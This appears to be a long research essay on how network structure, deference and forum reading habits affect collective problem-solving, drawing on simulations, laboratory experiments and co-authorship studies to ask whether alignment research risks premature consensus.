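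The equal networks also had about twice the density of the stars, so the number of links could explain the difference. However, Becker's doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), which includes the experiment, also reports simulations in which changing the density of an equal network made almost no difference. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the "key network property" for the wisdom of crowds.

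*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that centralisation isn't always bad, even for guesses. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 90 and one guesses 1,090. A network where everyone has equal influence settles at 190. A star settles at 161 if its hub is one of the nine, so a randomly chosen hub improves the result nine times out of ten. If the hub is the person who guessed 1,090, the star settles at 447. Taking the median guess would avoid the outlier's pull without a hub.

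Nobody chooses the leading figures of a research field at random, so the experiment probably exaggerates how unreliable hubs are. But choosing the hub by past success would hardly have helped these groups, because accuracy on one kind of question had almost no correlation with accuracy on another (about 0.03 to 0.04). Research skill presumably carries over between problems better than skill at guessing the number of candies in a jar, but skill at building AI systems may not carry over well to forecasting what they will do.

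### Opinions and evidence

In Zollman's simulations of six-person bandit networks, by contrast, inequality in the number of links per person did not predict failure. The two findings are compatible because researchers in the bandit model share results instead of opinions, and they count each result once. If the hub has bad luck, others who are still testing the option produce new results that can outweigh hers. In DeGroot averaging, there are no new results, and people count the hub's first opinion again whenever it comes back to them through someone else.

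Golub and Jackson draw the same contrast. In any connected bandit network, however unequal, one person who never gives up the better option can lead everyone else to adopt it. But when people only average opinions, someone with excellent information has no more influence than anyone else would have in the same network position.

A six-person network also leaves little room for inequality in the number of contacts, since a hub can have at most five. Bala and Goyal's royal family example shows that hubs can do harm in larger bandit networks. Hubs can also help a group search for solutions. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* notes that someone at the centre almost certainly has access to all the critical information, though it also cites evidence that the centre can become a bottleneck.

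Alignment researchers can test some claims directly but not others. If a team reports that its tool finds hidden goals in a test model, others with access to the model can run the tool themselves, so the team's fame matters little. But nobody can yet test whether the tool will work on a far more capable system. On that question researchers have to rely more on each other's judgment, so a mistaken central figure can do more damage.

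### When deference is right

Equal influence is best only when people are equally reliable. When they aren't, Zollman notes, the more reliable people should have more connections. If everyone's errors are independent, each person's opinion should be weighted in proportion to one over the square of their typical error. Someone whose errors are typically half as large as other people's should therefore get four times the weight.

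The hub in the star of ten has five times as much influence as anyone else. This is justified if her typical error is about 45% of theirs, which seems plausible for an experienced researcher among beginners. In a star of 1,000, the hub has 500 times as much influence, which is justified only if her typical error is about 1/22 of theirs. Deferring to one person therefore becomes harder to justify as a field grows.

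This calculation gives experts too little weight if everyone else tends to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two people's errors, the average of 1,000 opinions is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. An expert who reached her view separately then deserves much more weight than any one of the thousand. But if the others make the same mistakes because they all learned from her, they shouldn't give her extra weight because their mistakes are shared.

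People also have to know who is better informed. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated communities of 20 to 200 scientists to see whether the most copied scientists are the most accurate. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that she fits to experimental results. The scientists share data, copy parts of one another's theories, and judge a theory by how well it fits the data they already have. Only the modellers can see how well a theory predicts the rest of the simulated world.

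The more flexible the theories were, the less closely a scientist's influence matched her accuracy. With the most flexible theories, scientists chose whom to copy no better than chance. A flexible theory can fit both the real pattern and the random noise in its own data, so it looks excellent until someone tests it on new data. The scientists in the model ignore fame and seniority and copy only what appears to work. Real scientists, who also respond to prestige, may choose less well.

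The more a community copied apparently successful scientists, the better its worst theories were and the worse its best ones, while the average hardly changed. Even when such communities were good at recognising accurate colleagues, their best theories had a median error of 88, compared with 68 in communities that ignored apparent success. Whether copying would help alignment research depends on whether the field needs to get rid of bad methods more than it needs one excellent method.

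Louis and Dubova then used an optimiser to find the habits that made a community's theories look best, which were strong copying of success and using the most flexible theories available. Communities with these habits looked more successful than 81% of randomly configured ones but actually did better than only 32%. A few scientists had most of the influence, which was distributed about as unequally as citations are in five real sciences. This similarity is weak evidence that real scientists behave the same way, because citations are unequal for many other reasons, such as older papers having had longer to collect them.

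### Central figures in alignment research

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that shaped much of the early research on alignment. Founders have an advantage over equally good researchers who arrive later, because everyone who joins after the founders can read their work. Prolific writers have a similar advantage because their work is hard to miss.

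Forum users often named Ajeya Cotra in the survey on AI timelines, which is evidence that she is a hub on that one question. Their answers don't show how much final influence she has, because that also depends on how much other people influence her. Co-authorship records don't show this either, since people can work together without adopting each other's opinions. A better test would be to record many researchers' forecasts over time and see whether the forecasts move further after a prominent person changes her mind than after a less prominent person does. The test would have to account for news that changes everyone's mind at once.

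LessWrong also gives heavier votes to users with more karma, its measure of reputation. Suppose an established user's vote is worth ten points and a newcomer's is worth one. Three established users who dislike a post outweigh 29 newcomers who like it. By the rule for weighing independent opinions, ten to one is fair if the established user's typical error is about a third of the newcomer's. Karma is at best a rough guide to accuracy, because people also earn it by writing a lot and by writing what other users like. Users with heavier votes also have more say over who gains karma. Votes affect which posts people notice but don't directly change anyone's opinion, so their influence is probably weaker than the ratio suggests.

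Reading lists matter most for people who haven't formed a view yet. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot averaging to communities where many members start with no opinion. An opinion's final weight then depends largely on how many of these members are closer in the network to its holder than to anyone else with an opinion. Suppose ten members of a field have views on which agenda is best and ninety newcomers have none. If 45 of the newcomers first hear from the same person, her view gets about 46% of the weight, even if everyone has the same number of links. Whoever chooses the readings for a popular introductory course could have this effect without writing about alignment themselves. A list that presents several agendas through their own supporters would spread the weight more evenly.

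Funders can affect a field even if researchers ignore their opinions, because they help decide which research happens. Suppose ten teams are working on a promising agenda and early results are disappointing. If each team has a 50% chance of giving up and they decide independently, the chance that all ten give up is about one in a thousand. If all ten depend on one funder with a 50% chance of giving up, the chance that the agenda ends is 50%. Two independent funders supporting five teams each would reduce that to 25%. A large funder may well be better informed than any one team, since it sees proposals and results from all of them, but it would have to be far better informed to make up for the loss of nine separate decisions.

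Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Cotra worked there when she published the forecast that made her well known. A researcher who sees the field's main funder and its most trusted forecaster agree may therefore be hearing much the same opinion twice.

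## Do groups of people behave as the models predict?

The simulated researchers are programmed to copy a better solution exactly and at once, or to give each opinion a fixed weight, and real people might do neither. Experimenters have therefore paid groups of people to solve problems while controlling who could see whose work. The best-known experiments resemble the landscape models more than the bandit model.

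The experiments' results seem to contradict each other, partly because the experimenters reduced contact in different ways. Some removed links, while others kept the number of links the same but lengthened the paths, so news took more steps to travel between people. Experimenters call a network with short paths "efficient", but it needn't be dense. A star, for example, has very few links but short paths.

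### Searching for the best solution

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers, and they and their neighbours could see the score each guess earned. Like simulated researchers, group members tended to converge on similar solutions, even when a different one was just as good. In two further experiments, networks made of local cliques did better when the problem called for broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better when little exploration was needed. *Learning along with others* (2013), which reviews experiments and simulations of this kind, also reports that the best network changes systematically with the difficulty of the search. This dependence on the problem fits the landscape models well.

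Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, then chose a problem that was supposed to favour slow networks and got the opposite result. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a hidden map for the point with the highest payoff. In the networked games, each person had 15 turns and saw the choices and payoffs of three others.

Groups in the more efficient networks earned higher payoffs. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, re-analysed 232 of the games and found that the average payoff per turn fell by 4.65 points for each extra step in the average path. Paths averaged 2.20 steps in the most efficient network and 3.87 in the least efficient, which implies a difference of about 8 points per turn. But there were only eight networks. The chance of a slope this steep if path length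 made no difference was 1% when He and colleagues treated each game as a data point, but 8% when they used one average per network.

Both sides of the argument about communication cite this experiment. Supporters of fast networks cite it because the efficient networks did better. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) cites it as evidence against clustering, since people explored less when their contacts were also linked to each other. These readings are compatible, but the experiment can't show whether a field has too many links, because all eight networks had 24 of 120 possible links, a density of 0.20.

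Copying did little harm because people copied loosely. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, someone who copies a colleague adopts exactly the same solution. Mason and Watts' participants chose a point within three grid squares of a neighbour's last choice on 54% of their turns. A circle of that size contains 29 points, so a person who copied roughly was still exploring the same hill. The average distance between two players fell from 43 squares to 10 over the game, so they had not all gathered in one place by the end. Mason and Watts also found that the network affected when people chose to explore, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents follow the same rule in every network. Barkoczi and Galesic's distinction between copying the best solution and copying the most common one may also explain part of the conflict.

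In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) made the copying exact again. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics to build predictive models. In one trial, participants had to predict a large company's weekly sales from any combination of 14 variables, which allows 2^14 = 16,384 models. In each of 15 rounds, they could add or remove one variable or replace their whole model with one they could see. If a change made the model worse, the software undid it.

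Each of the eight trials compared two groups that started with identical models. In one group everyone was linked to everyone else, and in the other each person was linked to four neighbours. Seven trials used groups of ten and the last used groups of twenty.

The sparse group did better than the complete group in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, the chance that the same kind of group would do better every time would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or one in 128. The best model in the sparse groups was 20% better on average than the best in the complete groups. Sparse groups found the best possible model in four trials, and complete groups never found it.

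The complete groups led at first. After one round, their average model was 69% better than the sparse groups', because 64% of their members had immediately copied the best one available. That meant only three or four people in a group of ten were starting from a different model. People in both kinds of group explored equally often, but those in the sparse groups were more spread out, so they found 36% more distinct models with the same amount of exploring.

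This is the strongest experimental support for sparse networks, and it comes from conditions very close to Lazer and Friedman's simulation. Unlike Mason and Watts' players, participants could not accept a temporary loss to get off a low peak. To give everyone the same amount to read, Brackbill and Centola also showed everyone in the complete network the same four models, the group's best. The harm may have come from this shared list as much as from the number of links.

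The two experiments also measured success differently. The slope that He and colleagues calculated covers all 15 turns, which rewards groups that find a decent solution early. Brackbill and Centola were mainly interested in where the groups finished. If they had stopped after the first round, they would have concluded that dense networks were better.

### Working apart and then together

Some problems can't be solved by copying the best existing solution, because the answer combines several discoveries. Derex and Boyd (2016) gave groups of six people a virtual chemistry task with three levels of compounds to discover. In some groups all six worked together, while in others they worked in three pairs and exchanged members twice. The groups split into pairs got further through the levels, according to *Collective minds*, a review of how networks affect group thinking.

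For example, suppose a discovery needs components from two lines of work, and everyone in a fully connected group copies whichever line succeeds first. Then nobody has the other component. If the group is instead split into three separate pairs that each pick a line at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is 2 × (1/2)^3, or 1/4. The other three-quarters of the time, the group has both components, and someone who changes pairs can combine them.

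Pairs that never exchanged members could not have done this. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes modelling in which an intermediate number of links worked best, because with too few links people had trouble combining their findings. So these results support partial contact but give no reason to expect that less contact is always better.

People can also be in contact only some of the time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of points. In some groups, members saw each other's routes in every round. In others, they saw them only in occasional rounds or never. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made people explore less. Groups with occasional contact did about as well on average as those with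 constant contact, and found the best route about as often as those with no contact. Their routes improved most when members saw each other's work after a period apart.

When the software saved people's own best route for them to reload and modify, their average solution was better but they explored less, much as with constant contact. So people can get stuck on a good solution without anyone else's influence, because they can always go back to it.

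### Finding facts and forming theories

In most of these experiments, people learn exactly how good a solution is as soon as they try it. Shore and colleagues used a task with no such feedback. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. Once a minute, each person could search for a new clue. They could also pass clues to their contacts, record answers and look at their contacts' answers. A typical question took about five clues to answer, and some clues were useless or misleading. Participants earned money for each minute they had a correct answer recorded, but they didn't find out whether it was correct until the end.

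The study compared four networks over 51 runs with 352 people. The first had four tight cliques with a few links between them. The second had similar cliques arranged in a hierarchy. The third was the clique network with some of its links rewired into shortcuts, and the fourth was a ring.

People in the cliques duplicated less work. Shore and colleagues estimate that members of the clique network found each fact about 4.0 times, compared with 4.8 in the ring, because people could see what their contacts had already found and searched for something else. But the cliques did worse at producing theories. The ring and the rewired network each recorded about six more distinct answers than the clique network, from a baseline of 35. People whose contacts were linked to each other also copied more wrong answers. People with more contacts copied more overall, but were no more likely to copy wrong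 answers.

The clique network still earned the most, because finding the facts mattered more in this task than having many theories. It earned about $3.92 a minute as a group, while the rewired network earned 36 cents a minute less and the ring earned 66 cents less. The difference between the clique network and the hierarchy was too small to be statistically significant.

The comparison with the rewired network is the most informative because the two networks had almost the same number of links, 29 in the rewired network and 28 in the clique network, so density can't explain the gap. The rewired network also had shorter paths, averaging 1.99 steps against 2.47. Short paths went with higher payoffs in Mason and Watts' experiment but with lower earnings in this one. Neither density nor path length seems to predict how well a group will do unless one also knows what its members have to find.

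Alignment research involves both kinds of work. If ten teams are looking for ways a model can misbehave, they waste less effort when each knows what the others have tried. If they are trying to explain why models misbehave, early agreement on one explanation may be harmful. Forum posts often contain both results and the author's interpretation of them, so readers can't easily get the results without the interpretation.

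### Shared estimates

When a group only has to estimate a number, communication can make every member more accurate while making the group less accurate. Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), in *The kind of group you want to belong to*, analysed this with equations that relate the accuracy of a group to the accuracy and diversity of its members. If the members' estimates are s_i, their average is c and the truth is θ, then

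$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(s_i-c)^2$$

The first term on the right is the members' average squared error and the second is their diversity. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average squared error is 967 and their diversity is 867, so the squared error of their average guess, 110, is only 100. Suppose they then talk and all settle on 120. Their average squared error falls to 400, but their diversity falls to zero, so the group's squared error rises from 100 to 400.

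In two experiments, Jönsson and colleagues found that groups were more accurate in a small-world network, where people have mostly local contacts plus a few shortcuts, than in a complete network. Pérez, Zamora and Eguíluz (2016), in *Collective Intelligence*, gave each person part of the information needed for a guess. They found no significant difference in accuracy between regular lattices and random networks, even though random networks usually have much shorter paths and so spread information faster.

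### Recovering from a false start

*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* reports an experiment with 1,620 people in seven kinds of network, which tested whether groups can escape a premature consensus. Early clues pointed towards a wrong answer, and later clues corrected it. Groups with more centralised networks were better at giving up the wrong answer.

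This counts against the view that central figures cause bad consensus, but the benefit appeared only where the links ran both ways. It did not appear where people on the outside follow a core that doesn't follow them back, as is usual online. A central figure who hears everyone's new evidence can change the group's mind, but she is less likely to hear it if she writes for thousands of readers and reads little of what they write, however willing she is to change her own mind.

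People can also abandon a correct belief because others reassure them. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020) reports on 2,480 people in 108 groups who had to decide whether to evacuate from a danger that might or might not be real. When the danger was real, people who could communicate evacuated less often than isolated individuals because false reassurance spread among them. They also evacuated less often when there was no danger. Whether communication helped therefore depended on whether missed dangers or false alarms were worse.

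### Groups of AI agents

He and colleagues also ran Mason and Watts' game with AI agents instead of people. Their study is the closest thing to a recent replication. They used the same eight networks, with 16 copies of an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and gave each copy its own past results and those of its three neighbours. They used new maps because the originals weren't publicly available, so the size of the effect can't be compared directly with the one found in people.

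With the standard instructions, path length made no detectable difference. Almost every copy moved first to the exact centre of the map (7,677 of 7,680 first choices), so a group of sixteen started from the same point and spent the next few rounds spreading out.

He and colleagues fixed this by adding one sentence telling each agent to make its first choice at random. Payoffs rose by an average of 9.4 points per turn, and the groups got within a point of the highest peak in 62–76% of games, up from 25–54%, depending on how rugged the map was. The efficient networks now did better, as they had with people, but the difference between the best and worst networks was less than three points. Contrary to Lazer and Friedman's prediction, sparse or slow networks had no special advantage on the more rugged maps.

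The AI agents converged much more tightly than people. Those with random starts copied a neighbour on 86% of turns, compared with 54% for people, and by the last round two agents were typically two or three squares apart. Their copying was also less selective. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), but the correlation was weaker among the AI agents, at 0.42 with random starts and 0.25 without.

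The study used one model, one set of instructions and one type of problem, and better models might behave differently. But it suggests that a research group that uses many copies of the same AI system to explore should consider the copies' starting points before considering which copies can communicate. The same may be true for people who learned the field from the same reading list.

### How the experiments compare

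The table covers the experiments that compared different amounts or arrangements of contact. In the second column, "less contact" includes fewer links, pauses, and longer paths.

| Task | How people had less contact | Did it help? | By how much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing numbers with hidden scores | Local cliques instead of long-range links | Yes on problems needing broad exploration, no on easier ones | Varied with the problem |
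| Searching a map | Longer paths, same number of links | No | About 8 points per turn worse in the slowest network than in the fastest |
| Building predictive models | Four contacts instead of the whole group | Yes | Best model 20% better |
| Discovering compounds | Pairs that exchanged members | Yes | Reached further levels |
| Finding the shortest route | Occasional instead of constant contact | Yes | Found the best route more often, with a similar average |
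| Working out details of an attack | A ring instead of cliques | No | 66 cents a minute less per group, from a baseline of $3.92 |
| Estimating quantities | Small-world instead of complete network | Yes | More accurate in both experiments |
| Guessing from partial information | Lattices instead of random networks | No difference | None detected |
| Searching a map, with AI agents | Longer paths, same number of links | No | Up to about 2 points per turn worse with random starts, no clear effect without |

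The rows don't all test the same thing, so counting them would be misleading. Only the rows on predictive models, compounds and estimates compare a fully connected group with one in which each person has fewer contacts, and less contact helped in all three. These results are reasonable evidence that complete networks are too dense for some problems. They provide little evidence about whether a network that is already fairly sparse would benefit from losing more links, and the poor performance of the ring in the attack task suggests that it might not.

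Copying also seems to matter more than contact. Less contact helped most clearly where people could see a better solution and copy it in full, while efficient networks did well where people copied loosely. This agrees with the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?*, where sparse networks worked better for copying and dense ones for collaboration.

### From the laboratory to alignment research

A research field probably can't converge as fast as the laboratory groups did. Participants who built predictive models could adopt a colleague's work with one click, and most of those in the complete network did so in the first round. An alignment researcher who changes agendas may need months to learn new methods and may have to change employers. During that time, work on the old agenda continues and its results may improve. The stubborn researchers in Zollman's model were also slow to switch, and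 extra links improved their results. The quality of the final solution also matters more than a fast start when the work lasts years instead of 15 turns.

The biggest difference from alignment research is that participants usually saw an exact score for every solution. In Brackbill and Centola's experiment, they didn't have to argue about which model predicted sales better. Alignment researchers have no such score, which could keep several agendas going for longer than the experiments suggest, or could lead people to copy whatever is popular. The attack task comes closest to alignment research because participants never knew whether they were right. People in tight clusters were more likely to copy mistakes in that task, but it still had a correct answer, and the available clues were enough to find it.

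Paid volunteers also have different motives from researchers who chose their problem. Participants in the modelling competitions could earn at most $10, and only for accurate predictions, so they had no reason to stay with an unusual approach out of curiosity or conviction, as researchers often do. But Brackbill and Centola assigned starting solutions at random, which guaranteed some variety. Researchers who all had the same mentors may lack this variety before they exchange any results, and removing communication links later won't create it.

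Shore and colleagues also note that they could impose a network on strangers but not reproduce the trust and shared history of real working relationships. Studies of existing groups include these, but can't easily separate cause from effect. *Network Structure, Efficiency, and Performance in WikiProjects* (2018) examined teams of volunteers who edit Wikipedia articles on a common subject. Projects tended to perform better when editors each had fewer collaborators, and also when the paths between editors were short. That combination is consistent with both the modelling competitions and Mason and Watts' game. But an easy subject might both need fewer collaborators per article and produce better articles, in which case cutting links would not help.

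Alignment fellowships could run a closer test than any of these. A programme with several small groups working on the same open problem could randomly choose which groups see each other's interim results, then ask outside researchers to judge the finished projects without knowing which group produced them. The projects would last months, and the participants would care about the problem and have no exact scores for deciding whose work to copy.

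## How are alignment researchers connected?

The concern about premature consensus depends on the assumption that alignment researchers see most of one another's results, mainly through a few forums. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Most studies of the field use data on coauthorship, a few use citations, and hardly any use data on who reads whom. Data on reading would match the bandit model most closely, because the model is about whose results people see.

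A co-authorship network can look completely different from the network of who sees whose results. If 1,000 researchers work in teams of five and write papers only with their own team, each team has 10 co-authorship links. That makes 2,000 links out of 499,500 possible ones, a density of 0.4%. But if they all post every result on one forum and all read it, the network of who sees whose results is complete. Someone who looked only at the co-authorship map would think the teams were isolated. Co-authorship can also exaggerate contact. A paper with 100 authors creates 4,950 links, more than the 4,500 created by 100 ten-author papers with no authors in common, though many of its authors may never have looked at one another's results.

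Citations reflect reading more closely, but they miss the event that matters most in the bandit model, when a researcher reads discouraging results and gives up an approach. She will probably never write a paper on that approach, and so never cite the results that discouraged her.

### Safety and ethics researchers

The largest co-authorship study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines whether people who work on AI safety collaborate with people who work on AI ethics. It associates safety with deceptive or uncontrollable systems and catastrophic risks, and ethics with present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something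 else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers.

In this network, 83.1% of links joined two people in the same community. Of the links involving safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and of those involving ethics researchers, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because each link between the communities counts once in the total but lowers both separate percentages. These figures imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to community, about 51 in 100 links would have joined people in the same community.

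The real separation is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers. Co-authors share at least the keywords of their joint paper, so they tend to get the same label automatically. Roytburg and Miller check their result against networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the check can't correct for it.

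Another problem is how the calculation treats people who work on both topics. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had papers that matched keywords from both lists, and only 27% matched safety keywords alone. The three percentages for links are exactly consistent with each other if every author in the calculation belongs to just one community. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out authors who work on both topics, who are the most likely to connect the communities, or to assign each of them to one community.

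The study's abstract also attributes over 85% of the connections between the communities to 5% of papers. The detailed results instead give a figure for authors: the 5% with the most links lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and 77.0% when they rewired the links at random while keeping each person's number of links. Most of this concentration arises because some people have far more co-authors than others, and very little of it is due to the divide between safety and ethics.

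Even a deep divide between the AI ethics and AI safety communities would do little to prevent premature consensus about alignment, because the diversity that matters in the bandit model is among people trying to solve the same problem. If safety researchers all dropped an agenda too early, ethics researchers might be unaffected, but most of them work on different questions and wouldn't take it up. There are some exceptions, such as how to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, which both communities study.

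### The 200-paper study

*What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students, is a smaller study of work that the alignment community considers important. It maps co-authorship in 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. The students see this as a sign of a dense community, but a connected network can be sparse. If 1,815 people were linked in a ring, all of them would be connected, but only 0.1% of the possible links between them would exist.

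People with more than one affiliation connect much of this network. They make up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of those who most often lie on the shortest chains between others. Most changed jobs mid-career, often between universities and companies. In the bandit model, people like this carry results between clusters. They also bring habits and opinions, so they could either correct a cluster's mistake or spread it.

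The students collected the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and then using LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, X and searches for prominent researchers. They checked their choices against four reading lists. One commenter objected that 200 papers were too few, since MATS, a mentoring fellowship in the field, had alone contributed to about 185. The same commenter suggested that fellowships might explain why universities appear so central, and the students agreed that a fellow might list a graduate programme as their affiliation even if they had done the work elsewhere. Another commenter pointed out that the list reflects what a few forums and teachers treat as the canon. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200.

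This selection affects the shape of the network as well as its size. Famous researchers are more likely to have several papers on reading lists, so they will look like hubs even if they are less central to the field. Groups whose work never made the reading lists are missing, although they may be the ones keeping unpopular approaches alive. The students plan to compare their map with one based on a larger and less selective collection, to help show how much of the pattern comes from how they chose papers.

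### Comparison with the simulated networks

The preprint by Roytburg and Miller also reports the share of pairs of safety researchers who are connected through co-authors within a given number of links. The table compares these shares with those in simple networks of 1,233 people, the number of authors in the study who had published only on safety. The figures for the simple networks are calculations that are not from the study.

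| Network | Pairs within 3 links | Pairs within 5 links | Pairs within 7 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wheel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two complete clusters with one link between them | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Teams of ten in a ring, with one link between neighbouring teams | 2.4% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Cycle | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Safety researchers, by co-authorship | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |

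Safety researchers' co-authorship network best matches a set of loosely joined clusters with some well-connected members. It is nothing like a complete network or a wheel. It is also not a ring of teams, because about ten times as many pairs of researchers are connected within seven links as within three, and growth this fast requires shortcuts between distant teams or people with many co-authors.

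The table shows how far apart researchers are as collaborators, but they publish their results for everyone, so evidence can reach them faster than it would through co-authors alone. If they learned of results only from their co-authors, this would be the kind of sparse network that Zollman recommends.

The same data cast doubt on the idea that safety and ethics researchers form two isolated communities. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. On this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

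### What citations add

Safety papers have readers far outside the field. ETO, a Georgetown University group that tracks emerging technologies, reports in *The state of global AI safety research* that the average safety article has 33 citations and the average AI article has 16. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) finds that papers on the safety of language models influence an average of more than four scientific fields, sometimes including medicine. But a paper can have thousands of citations without reaching researchers who work on a rival agenda.

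*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of papers found through citations. Its creator started with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, judged about 3,000 of these to be clearly about AI safety. Most of the papers that cited several safety papers were therefore not clearly about safety themselves, which again suggests that the field isn't isolated.

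This method can't show whether the field contains separate camps, because a group that never cites the starting papers would not appear in the database. It also misses most forum posts, as its creator acknowledges. Even important papers can look obscure. A former member of the team behind Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability research, noted that the preprint versions of its papers have almost no citations. Other researchers presumably cite the website instead.

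The PhD students considered using citations but decided against it. Many of the field's posts and preprints are recent, which makes it hard to adjust fairly for a paper's age. Authors also cite work for different reasons, whether to agree, to disagree or just to be polite. But for tracing evidence, a critical citation is as useful as an approving one, since both show that the citing author knew about the result.

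### How central are the forums?

The field used to depend much more on personal contact. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, says that in 2017 it was practically impossible to learn the subject from public material, so people had to talk to a few core researchers, mostly those around MIRI and Paul Christiano, an early alignment researcher. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 to change this. Its aim, quoted in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, was to give established researchers and newcomers an online hub. The forum connected people who had previously been linked only through the same few experts.

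By 2022 much of the field's written work was on the forum. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, about three posts for every paper. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A researcher who followed the forum and one who followed arXiv could therefore both read a great deal and still see little of each other's evidence. The recent fall in the number of papers in the collection is an artifact of how they were gathered.

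The paper literature has since become very large. The database that Claude helped to build holds nearly 4,000 papers published since 2020. Its creator used a different definition from Kirchner and colleagues, so the two totals can't be compared to get a growth rate, and no recent count seems to cover both posts and papers with a single method. But 4,000 papers are too many for anyone to read, so the field can't literally be a complete network.

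The forums have grown too. In a request for donations, Lightcone reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in previous years and that new content had more than tripled, though much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. These figures don't show how many users do alignment research or which posts they read. If researchers spend as much time reading as before, they now see a smaller share of the new content.

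How alignment researchers choose what to read may matter more than how much they read. Suppose a field produces 100 results a month and each researcher has time for ten. If everyone picks at random, each result reaches about a tenth of the field. If everyone picks the ten with the most votes, those ten reach the whole field and the other 90 reach almost nobody. The network is equally dense in both cases, but in the second a few misleading results can affect everyone, as in Bala and Goyal's royal family example.

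There is some evidence of this kind of filtering. In *A lot is happening. How do you keep on top of things?*, one person reports rarely visiting the forums' homepages and following them through podcast feeds that include only posts with at least 30 karma. The same person reads about a fifth of the items saved for later, and also relies on Twitter, newsletters, and private Slack and Signal groups that would not appear in any public record. This is only one case, but it illustrates how someone could follow the field closely and still miss most of what its forums publish.

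Researchers in AE Studio's survey accurately predicted which agendas were popular, but this is weaker evidence of shared reading, since they could have learned this from job advertisements and grants.

How central the forums are also depends on who counts as part of the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, includes work on cybersecurity and on keeping automatic control systems stable, and treats AI safety as an extension of traditional safety engineering. Many people who do this work may never have read LessWrong. The forums are probably central to researchers who came to alignment through concern about advanced AI, and much less important to the wider group. If so, a misleading forum post could discourage the first group from pursuing an approach while others continued with it, provided the others were working on the same problem.

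### Measuring whose results people see

The most relevant existing survey is about careers. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked, or were likely to work, on reducing catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. Asya reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. University groups came first with 25%, while Yudkowsky's writing had 11% and LessWrong had 4%. This counts against the idea that nearly everyone enters the field through one forum, although university groups may well have assigned readings from it.

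What draws a person into alignment research might not affect which agenda she works on five years later. For example, LessWrong could have drawn few people into the field and still change many researchers' plans each month. A similar survey could ask which results in the past six months changed what respondents intended to work on, and where they first saw those results. It should also ask whether they looked at the evidence or relied on someone's summary, since that would help distinguish the bandit model from deference.

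People remember famous results more easily than obscure ones, so open-ended survey questions would make the field look more centralised than it is. A better method would be to give researchers a random list of, say, 40 recent results, both encouraging and discouraging, and ask which they had known about within a month of publication. The average share who knew about a result would roughly estimate the density of the evidence network. It would be 100% in a complete network and 0.3% in a cycle of 1,000 people, where only the person who got the result and two neighbours would see it. Including a few invented results would show how often people falsely claim to have known about a result.

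The spread around the average would be just as informative. An average of 20% could mean that every result reaches a fifth of the field, or that a fifth of the results reach everyone. The survey could also show whether researchers know about results from rival agendas, and whether discouraging results reach as many researchers as encouraging ones. If few researchers outside a team hear about its failures, the field is less exposed to the problem in Zollman's model, though other teams may waste time repeating them.

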